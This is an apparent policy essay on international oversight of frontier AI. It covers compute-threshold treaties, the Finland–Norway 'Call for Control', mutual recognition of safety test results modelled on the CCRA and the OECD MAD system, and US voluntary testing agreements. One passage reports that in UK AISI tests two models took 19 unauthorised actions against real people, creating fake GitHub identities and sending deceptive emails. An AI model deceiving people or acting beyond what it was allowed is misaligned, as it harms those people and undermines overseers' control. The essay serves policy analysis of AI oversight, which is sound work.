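That is about $1.1 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. A run of 10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,100, so Miotti and Wasil's treaty would apply to hobbyists. It would also cover OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which Belfield estimates took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train.

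Some proposals go beyond regulation. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban development above 2.5 × 10^25. That upper limit is just above GPT-4's training compute, so he may have meant to stop the frontier roughly where it then stood, and it would have ruled out Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10^24 FLOP for an international consortium.

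Scholefield and colleagues recommend a more moderate treaty. Auditors would examine any model above a compute threshold, along with its developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would give the existing Network power over companies.

Common certification would also depend heavily on the evaluations. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these tests and cite a 2024 statement by Britain's institute that evaluations could not then serve a "certification" function. They recommend auditing security and governance as well, so that an audit would not rely on the model's test results alone. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide positive evidence that a model was safe. But this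 rule would in effect ban models if the tests couldn't provide that evidence.

### The Call for Control

These were all researchers' and campaigners' proposals until 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal. Its text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

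- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments "when capability thresholds are crossed".

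The 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, along with those of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Japan and South Korea were also missing, so only half of the Network's ten members signed at the launch.

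A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended computer network, so someone has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed one. The Call is not binding, and it does not specify which capabilities count, how to test for them, or which body would judge the results, so a government could sign it without accepting anyone else's findings.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call's text is more modest. It mentions verification but not inspectors or certificates, and it includes no trade penalties. Under the Call, governments would meet if a model crossed a threshold, whereas Trager and colleagues would want the model's home country to have licensed it already.

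António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call on the day it was launched (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). By the next day, support had grown to 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). By the end of October, more than 30 leaders supported it.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body with a narrower task: to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, although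 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the Call.

Guterres was the Call's best-placed supporter. In November, two months after the Call, he urged member states at a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported.

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather see the EU and the American government enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

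Trager and colleagues tried to answer this in advance. They recommended that a summit set milestones and that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months, leaving the detailed standards for later. A small group of governments could start it and admit others over time. It might not need a treaty, since governments founded the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without one. Three years later no such organisation exists. Starting small may still be faster, but governments have had time to try it. Under the plan, governments could still enforce existing law in the meantime, as Spielkamp wants.

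The absence of the United States is a bigger problem, because most of the leading developers are American. In September the White House and six American technology companies agreed on voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might make membership more attractive, but it offers little to a government that doesn't want binding rules.

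Other supporters would therefore put pressure on the companies. According to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with the EU, should open their markets only to developers that accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on a joint agenda before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. At Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly proposed making market access depend on accepting the principles of his Paris appeal, which Libnanews reported had included no timetable or sanctions.

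In the EU the threat has some legal force, because the Commission can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But a government that shuts out an American model also deprives its own companies and researchers of it, and they lose more if the model is far better than the alternatives. A country acting alone would take that loss and gain little influence, so the plan needs many large markets to act together. Of the five countries outside the EU that LaForge and Orr would rely on, only South Africa was among the Call's first signatories.

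## The case for accepting each other's test results

Governments can start coordinating their oversight of frontier AI without waiting for a new international body. Two national institutes could begin by accepting each other's test results, and others could join later.

### One thorough test instead of ten hurried ones

If the Network's ten members each tested the same six new frontier models a year, they would carry out 60 evaluations. If two members tested each model and the other eight accepted the results, the Network would carry out only 12 evaluations, and the testers could spend far longer on each.

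The extra time probably matters more than the money. As an illustration, assume that a thorough evaluation has a 90 per cent chance of finding a dangerous capability that a model really has, and that a hurried one has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that every tester misses it is then:

- with ten hurried evaluations, 0.8^10 ≈ 11 per cent
- with one thorough evaluation, 10 per cent
- with two thorough evaluations, 0.1^2 = 1 per cent

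This arithmetic treats the testers' mistakes as independent, which they rarely are. Institutes that use the same prompts and test questions will tend to miss the same things. That makes the ten hurried tests less reliable than they look, but it also weakens the two thorough ones, so the two institutes running those should use different methods.

Few people can evaluate frontier models. A biological test, for example, needs someone who understands both laboratories and language models. A testing institute also needs secure computers and the developer's trust. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries then wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By October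 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A government without those relationships could open an institute and still wait a long time for an unreleased model to test.

Repeated testing also causes delay, because the developer's engineers have to support each team of testers. If a developer could support two institutes at once and each needed three weeks, ten institutes would take 15 weeks. By then the developer may be selling a newer model.

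The main danger is that partners will adopt one institute's mistakes. This risk is greater for reassuring results. When testers find that a model can break into a well-defended network, they can show the run in which it did so, and a partner can repeat it. A partner can't check a reassuring result this way. Institutes could therefore begin by accepting each other's alarming findings, and accept reassuring ones only after checking how the other institute works.

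### Security certificates for IT products

Governments already accept each other's security tests for products such as firewalls and smart cards. In 1993 the seven organisations responsible for the North American and European security criteria began merging them into one set, the Common Criteria. Five governments agreed in 1998 to recognise certificates based on it, and their agreement grew into the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a guide from the Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF), lists 28 signatories, including the United States, Japan, India and Pakistan.

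A manufacturer takes its product to a licensed laboratory, which tests it against a stated list of security requirements. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members recognise. A Japanese printer company, for example, can obtain a certificate in Japan and show it to a ministry in Canada. The certificate confirms that the product met the stated requirements, but the ministry still decides whether those requirements are enough for its purposes.

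Only some CCRA members issue certificates. Germany's cybersecurity authority, the BSI, lists 15 foreign certification bodies in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. The other members only accept certificates, and Cyprus joined on those terms in July 2025, as its Digital Security Authority announced. The same division would suit the Network, because a country without a large institute could accept results before it produced any.

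Before members trust a new certification body's certificates, experts from other countries follow the body through a real evaluation to see whether it supervises its laboratories properly. Members also reassess established bodies every few years.

The arrangement also limits how much the members must accept. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product. At level 2 the evaluators mainly test the product and study its design documents, while at level 4 they also look at source code. Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014. Then, after about 15 years of experience, they lowered the limit to level 2 unless the evaluation follows a shared protection profile, a list of requirements and tests that an international group has written for one type of product. They made the change because they wanted results that different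 laboratories could reproduce. AI evaluations that depend on an expert's skill at elicitation are likely to be hard to reproduce too.

A further exception covers national security. Under SOG-IS (1999), a narrower European agreement, a government need not recognise a certificate when it is considering the product for protecting classified information, "in respect of that application only". The CCRA has a similar clause. A government could accept a French certificate for a firewall in its tax office and still test the same firewall itself before putting it on a military network.

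The CCRA did not require a treaty. It is not legally binding, and its members have agreed not to try to enforce it in court. It works because a member that ignored its partners' certificates could expect them to ignore its own.

### Safety data on chemicals

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a stricter system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, every other member must accept the data, as APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains. The OECD created this duty through decisions of its Council, the first in 1981, so it didn't need a new treaty. Countries outside the organisation can also join.

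The Test Guidelines set out how to run a particular test, such as how long to expose fish to a chemical and what to record. Good Laboratory Practice covers how the laboratory works, and requires staff to write a plan before a study begins, put one person in charge, let a separate team check the work, and keep the raw data. Its principles go back to the 1970s, when American inspectors found serious errors and fraud in studies that companies submitted to regulators.

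National authorities inspect the laboratories and audit some of their studies. Teams from other countries then check how well each authority does this. A Korean regulator can therefore use a study from a Belgian laboratory that no Korean official has visited.

MAD requires governments to accept each other's test data but not each other's conclusions. After reading the same study, one regulator may ban a pesticide while another allows it with a warning label. This distinction is the most useful part of MAD for AI, because the allies disagree much more about what to do with a risky model than about the value of a well-run test.

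The savings are large, though nobody can measure them directly. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* puts them at about €309 million a year, and the system also reduces the number of tests on animals. An earlier estimate, which the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* cites, used figures from 2006 to 2008 and came to about €177 million a year after costs. Both depend on a guess about what governments would do without the system. The OECD assumes that companies would have to repeat 30 per cent of their tests on industrial chemicals. The basic tests for a new one cost about €250,000, so repeating 30 per cent of them would add:

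0.30 × €250,000 = €75,000

That is a modest sum for a large company. The tests for a new pesticide ingredient cost €21.5 million, 86 times as much, so repeating even a small share of them would be expensive.

MAD has also had to adapt to new products. When companies began to make nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles, OECD countries organised tests on particular materials to find out which guidelines needed changing. According to the OECD, a 2013 recommendation then brought much of the safety data on nanomaterials within MAD. AI institutes would have to adapt far more often. They can learn little from a chatbot test about a system that works alone for several days, so they would have to agree on a new method before they could accept each other's results for such a system.

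They also have no equivalent of the Test Guidelines yet. The three main international standards bodies issued a joint statement on AI in December 2025, but its four commitments, listed in ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), concern matters such as human rights and training rather than test methods. The good-practice guidance that the Network completed in July 2026 is closer to what mutual recognition requires.

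### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Recognition has also failed between close allies. The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States has six annexes, each covering one group of products, but only three came into operation as planned.

| Annex | What each side would accept from the other | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication equipment | Tests and certificates | Came into operation |
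| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | Tests and certificates | Came into operation |
| Recreational craft | Tests and certificates | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | Tests and certificates | The EU suspended it |
| Medical devices | Inspection reports and some product evaluations | Never fully operational |
| Medicines | Reports of factory inspections | Began in 2017, complete for human medicines in 2019 |

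It is fairly easy for governments to accept each other's tests for radio interference. An engineer in Munich can measure a device's emissions and compare them with the American limit. The American communications regulator was also already moving towards private certification, so accepting European certification bodies was a small further step.

The US workplace safety agency insisted on assessing European test bodies under its own programme before it accepted their work on electrical safety. The EU had expected its own approval of those bodies to be enough, and it suspended the annex covering that work.

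The medical devices annex went further, because private firms in Europe would have evaluated some devices for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a forum of European and American consumer groups, called this an unacceptable transfer of public duties to private bodies in another country. The two sides never finished the work meant to build their confidence in each other's reviewers.

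The medicines annex did eventually work. It covers reports on whether factories follow good manufacturing practice, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), and leaves the approval of each drug to the importing side. The agreement gave the FDA and the European inspectorates three years to establish that their systems were equivalent. A recital in the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the US government's copy of the text, sets a high standard, requiring recognition to give the same assurance as a party's own procedures. The FDA had to judge each EU country's inspectorate separately, and the two sides did not finish in time.

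In 2012 Congress gave the FDA a more practical test, which let it recognise a foreign inspectorate capable of inspecting to American requirements, even if the two systems differed. From 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectors auditing one another. An amended annex took effect in November 2017, initially covering eight EU countries. The FDA recognised the last of the 28 member states in July 2019, more than 20 years after the original agreement came into force. Either side may still send its own inspectors to a factory.

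The number of European inspectorates explains only part of the delay. Canada concluded a similar agreement with the European Community in 1998 and had just as many inspectorates to assess as the FDA, but its medicines annex came into operation in 2003. The annex includes confidence-building phases, a list of the features of an inspectorate that each side should examine, and a two-way alert system. The FDA's slower progress probably came from American law and the agency's strict interpretation of equivalence.

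Frontier AI testing is more like factory inspection than radio measurement, because so much depends on how carefully people look. This is a reason to expect slow progress. But the Network has only ten members, most with one government institute each, and the institutes have worked together since 2024. Watching a partner run an actual evaluation would also take weeks, whereas the FDA spent years joining audits across Europe.

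The consumer groups also argued that these agreements make each side's rules harder to improve, because neither side can easily change its own without upsetting the arrangement. This objection applies to AI because institutes rewrite their tests continually. An agreement that fixed the test questions would be out of date within months, so it would have to specify what a good test must achieve and let each institute choose its questions.

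### The parts of an AI agreement

An AI recognition agreement could take most of its parts from these arrangements. The table sketches seven rules that it would need.

| Part | Draft rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Members accept results on named capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, as evidence; each keeps its own decision | MAD covers data and leaves conclusions to each regulator |
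| Qualified institutes | Only listed institutes produce results that others must accept; any member may accept them | Issuing and accepting members of the CCRA |
| Evidence package | The testing institute sends a full account of the test in an agreed format | Study plans and raw data under Good Laboratory Practice |
| Peer assessment | Experts from two other members observe a real evaluation before an institute joins the list, and again every two years | CCRA assessments; FDA observers at European audits |
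| Later findings | An institute that learns of a serious error or new danger tells all members within 48 hours | Alert system in the EU–Canada medicines annex |
| Right to refuse | A member may reject a result for classified uses, or for written reasons that it sends to the others | National-security exceptions for IT certificates |
| Expiry | A result lapses when the model changes materially, and after six months in any case | None that fits well |

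The evidence package would need the most detail, because a score alone shows little about how hard the testers tried. It should identify the exact version of the model and list the tools it could use, the number of attempts at each task, and the time experts spent improving its performance. It should also state whether the developer had switched off the safeguards. The testers should report what they could not do, for example because the developer gave them only ten days. A partner could then accept the result for the tasks tested and add a test where it found a gap.

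If members can reject any result without giving a reason, they have promised nothing, and the agreement amounts to reliance rather than recognition. But a member that can never refuse may have to accept a test that its own experts know to be bad. Requiring written reasons for each refusal is a reasonable compromise, because members could still refuse and the other institutes could use the reasons to correct the test. Frequent refusals of one institute's results would also be grounds for a new peer assessment.

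Chemical testing offers no good precedent for when results should expire, because a chemical stays the same after a laboratory tests it, while a developer can give a model new tools or further training within weeks of a test. Under the EU's rule, someone who modifies a model counts as its developer only if the modification uses a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be far too loose here, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The developer would therefore have to report every change to the model's weights, tools or safeguards, and the testing institute would decide whether to repeat all or part of the test. The six-month limit is needed because testers may learn to get more out of a model even if it hasn't changed.

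Suppose UK AISI tests a model in March and finds that it cannot attack the control systems of a power station. Canada's institute reads the evidence package, sees that the testers spent three weeks on elicitation, and accepts the result. In May the developer gives the model a tool for running code without supervision. The result lapses, so UK AISI repeats the tests that involve code. In June a Japanese team finds a prompting method that doubles the model's success rate. Japan alerts the other members, and Canada can act on the finding the same day without retesting the model.

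Recognising another government's test results saves work only where a government would otherwise carry out or require its own test. The EU therefore has the most to offer as a partner. Its Code of Practice already expects developers to bring in independent evaluators, so if the AI Office committed to counting British or Japanese results towards that duty, developers would avoid a test they would otherwise have to arrange. Canada has no frontier AI statute and so has little legal power to require tests. A similar promise between Canada and Australia would mainly save their two institutes time.

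### What governments have signed

Governments have signed several agreements that prepare for recognition, but none of them obliges anyone to accept a foreign test result.

The first was the memorandum that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to FedScoop's *Department of Commerce announces US, UK AI safety partnership*, five months after the two countries had announced their institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national laws and their contracts allow. That last condition matters for the evidence package because a developer's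 contract might prevent one institute from showing its records to another. The memorandum does not cover what either government should do with the other's findings.

Under the partnership they renewed in October 2026, Britain and Canada plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", the Cabinet Office announced. The phrase refers to security practices, such as how a company protects a model against theft, rather than to an institute's test results. The two countries will share sensitive reports, including urgent warnings, through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. An agreement that included Japan or the EU would need another route.

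Other agreements are similar. Under the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, the two countries may coordinate their work on "internationally recognised and interoperable" standards for evaluating AI. Britain and Norway agreed in November 2026 to explore sharing good practice in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain and the EU plan a digital partnership for 2027 that could cover AI safety. Their joint statement, quoted in ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, also refers to "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". Each side could keep that autonomy while recognising the other's test results, but not while recognising its approvals.

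The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 brings in more countries and also the developers. It came out of the remote meeting at which Japan's prime minister called for more exchange on risk assessment, and the French presidency published it as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Three of its commitments bear on recognition:

- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks.
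- They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them.
- They will create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

The text also gives the Network a role in making methods and results "more comparable". Comparable results would help a government decide whether to trust a foreign institute. But non-sensitive findings will usually leave out the details that matter most when testing whether a model can help with weapons. It is harder to say what institutes can share in private.

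Developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer could therefore keep its contracts with one or two institutes and refuse a third. The declaration also refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which would allow a government to adopt a foreign standard.

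Six governments signed at first. The list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil-society organisations, which were on the first-day list reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The declaration remains open to others.

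Only four of the Network's ten members are on the Dutch list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the EU sent no official representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The United States and the EU, the two most important partners for a recognition agreement, are therefore missing.

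*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. Their criticism applies more to the companies' promises than to cooperation between institutes. The CCRA isn't legally binding either, yet its members recognise each other's certificates because they agreed on precise tests and a way of checking each other's work. The Paris signatories have not yet agreed on such tests or checks.

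## The case for national control and voluntary standards

Under a recognition agreement, a government would still decide what to do about a risky model, but it would have to accept a partner's test as evidence. Supporters of national control would let each government decide whether to accept a partner's test. Each government would also set its own thresholds, arrange its own tests and make its own decisions about release. Officials and companies would adopt shared methods only if they found them useful.

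National control and voluntary standards are separate ideas, though people often argue for them together. National control concerns which government decides, while voluntary standards concern whether companies have to comply. The EU has national control but not voluntary standards, because it has not promised to accept anyone else's findings and its rules are binding. The US federal government combines national control with voluntary terms, so a weakness in its arrangements with companies is not always a weakness in national control.

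### Answering to voters

Supporters of national control argue that the people who bear the risk should choose the officials who decide. If an attacker used a new model to shut down a Canadian hospital's computers, Canadians would blame ministers in Ottawa and could vote them out. They would have no such power over the testers in London whose report the ministers relied on, and a Canadian parliamentary committee couldn't compel those testers to appear. Countries also have different things to lose. A government whose hospitals run on old software has good reason to be stricter about cyberattacks than one that has just replaced its hospitals' software.

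This is a strong argument against recognising foreign approvals but a weaker one against recognising foreign test results, which would still leave the decision to ministers at home. It also depends on the people affected by a release being able to vote on it, and a Kenyan bank customer who loses money to an attacker using an American model cannot vote in American elections.

Voters also need to see what their government is doing. In August 2026 the White House agreed with leading developers on a framework for reviewing models before release, but it did not plan to publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public could not learn which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who would get early access. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian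 agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Developers worry that foreign control would hurt them commercially. If an international body had to approve a model that would earn $300 million a month, a three-month delay would cost the developer $900 million and give a competitor time to catch up. If some of the officials came from a country with a rival developer, the company would suspect their motives, rightly or wrongly. The American government shares the worry. The American institute's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among the institute's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

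National control also lets foreign officials delay a developer. The European Commission can already order a company to restrict a model in the EU, and any other government could give itself the same power. National control assures the developer only that nobody abroad can hold up its release at home, and it may face ten separate reviews elsewhere. An agreement to recognise each other's test results would give no foreign official a veto, and would probably shorten the delays for a company that sells in many countries.

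### Speed and immature tests

A government acting alone can move quickly, especially if it only asks for cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Companies met at the White House to discuss the result on 4 August. By contrast, the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

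This comparison overstates the speed of the voluntary approach, because companies can agree to a framework long before they have working safeguards. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 and have until 31 January 2027, about four months, to put minimum internal controls in place. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later, on 1 January 2026. The whole process took longer, because the legislature had already spent most of a year on the bill, but one government can still pass a binding law fairly fast if it wants to. Speed is a much better argument against a treaty, which many governments must negotiate and then ratify.

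A more serious problem for common rules is that the tests are immature. In February 2026 the Network published a consensus on automated evaluations, which NIST called preliminary. Five months later, UK AISI ran security tests in which two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reported. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. It is now building new network controls and live monitoring. If a treaty had fixed the test conditions, the institute might have had to wait for other governments to agree to these changes.

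A fixed test also loses its value once developers know the questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, said that models adapt to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that no model has seen. Legislators can't keep those questions secret if they write them into a public statute.

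Governments can require developers to test their models without specifying the tests in law. The EU does this by leaving much of the detail to the Code of Practice, so officials can update the methods without amending the law. Today's tests are immature, which is a good reason to keep questions and pass marks out of legislation, and especially out of treaties, but it does not show that developers should be free to skip testing.

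### Several regulators, several rules

Nobody knows yet whether the EU's threshold works better than South Korea's higher one, or whether Britain does as well with a strong institute and no statute. If every ally adopted the same bad rule, they would all have the same gap in their oversight. Separate regulators can try different rules and copy the ones that work, as New York did with California's. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, although her government also signed the Paris Declaration.

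The results of these experiments would be hard to interpret, though, because a few companies sell the same models everywhere. If a developer runs extra tests to comply with EU rules and then releases the model in Japan, the Japanese public benefits from those rules, and Japan's lighter approach looks safer than it is.

The worst outcomes are also too rare to compare. Suppose one country's rules leave a 2 per cent chance of an AI disaster each year and another's cut it to 1 per cent. Treating the two countries' risks as independent, the chance that neither has a disaster in ten years is:

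0.98^10 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.82 × 0.90 ≈ 74 per cent

So after a decade, the two sets of rules would most likely look equally good, even if one were twice as dangerous. Governments could learn more from smaller, more common things, such as near misses, compliance costs and the faults that auditors find. But they would need some coordination to record these in the same way.

The White House does not accept this argument at home. Its 2026 policy proposal would override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Supporters of overriding state laws usually argue that companies in a national market should not have to follow 50 rulebooks. Much the same argument could apply to companies that sell to ten allied countries.

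### The American testing agreements

The United States is the most developed example of voluntary oversight. Its institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed.

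The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

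The June 2026 order added a separate national security review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Nolan's sources said that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it would miss the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

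Lawyers and critics disagree about how voluntary this is. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery it creates. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A company that wants federal contracts may well feel unable to refuse a review, so the government could gain much of the power of a licensing system without the published rules or right of appeal that a statute would normally provide.

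### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

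It has four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in xAI's place, and set the dates in the table.

| Layer | What each company agreed in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, and stop them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
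| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to judge, because by February anyone can ask whether a company has hired its auditor. The quality of the audit will be harder to judge. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose both. Two auditors could reach the same favourable verdict after very different amounts of work. A company with weak controls could also pass, as it could under the Illinois law.

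### What Washington coordinates with its allies

The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the Network and has tested with its British counterpart in a joint exercise that NIST lists among its recent news. But in February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, along with sound measurement. The institute's page now refers to ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

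The administration expects common standards to spread mainly through sales. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set the global standards, and describes exporting American technology to allies "from chips to models to standards". This could work, because a ministry in Singapore that buys an American model may find it easiest to use the documents and test methods that come with it. But Singapore would then be harmonising with rules it had no part in writing, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that each state should answer to its own voters.

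The United States coordinates much more closely on supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the materials, chips and energy behind AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens by calling a reliable supply chain indispensable to the participants' economic security. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. *Secure Foundations* (2026), Tulsa Today's reprint of the official announcement, lists the nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Six of the Network's ten members signed, and Canada, the EU, France and Kenya did not.

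The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology, which includes software and knowledge as well as goods, and on the need to protect it. Israel's government described one of the aims as preventing leaks of sensitive know-how, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The Declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
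- use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reported that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. None of the groups is dedicated to model testing, though the one on security and resilience could take it up. Even on supply chains, the text commits participants to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules.

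The American government probably cooperates more on supply chains than on model testing because it needs its partners' supplies. No country makes every material, machine and component that an AI data centre requires, but the American government can test American models without foreign help.

### Promises that companies can take back

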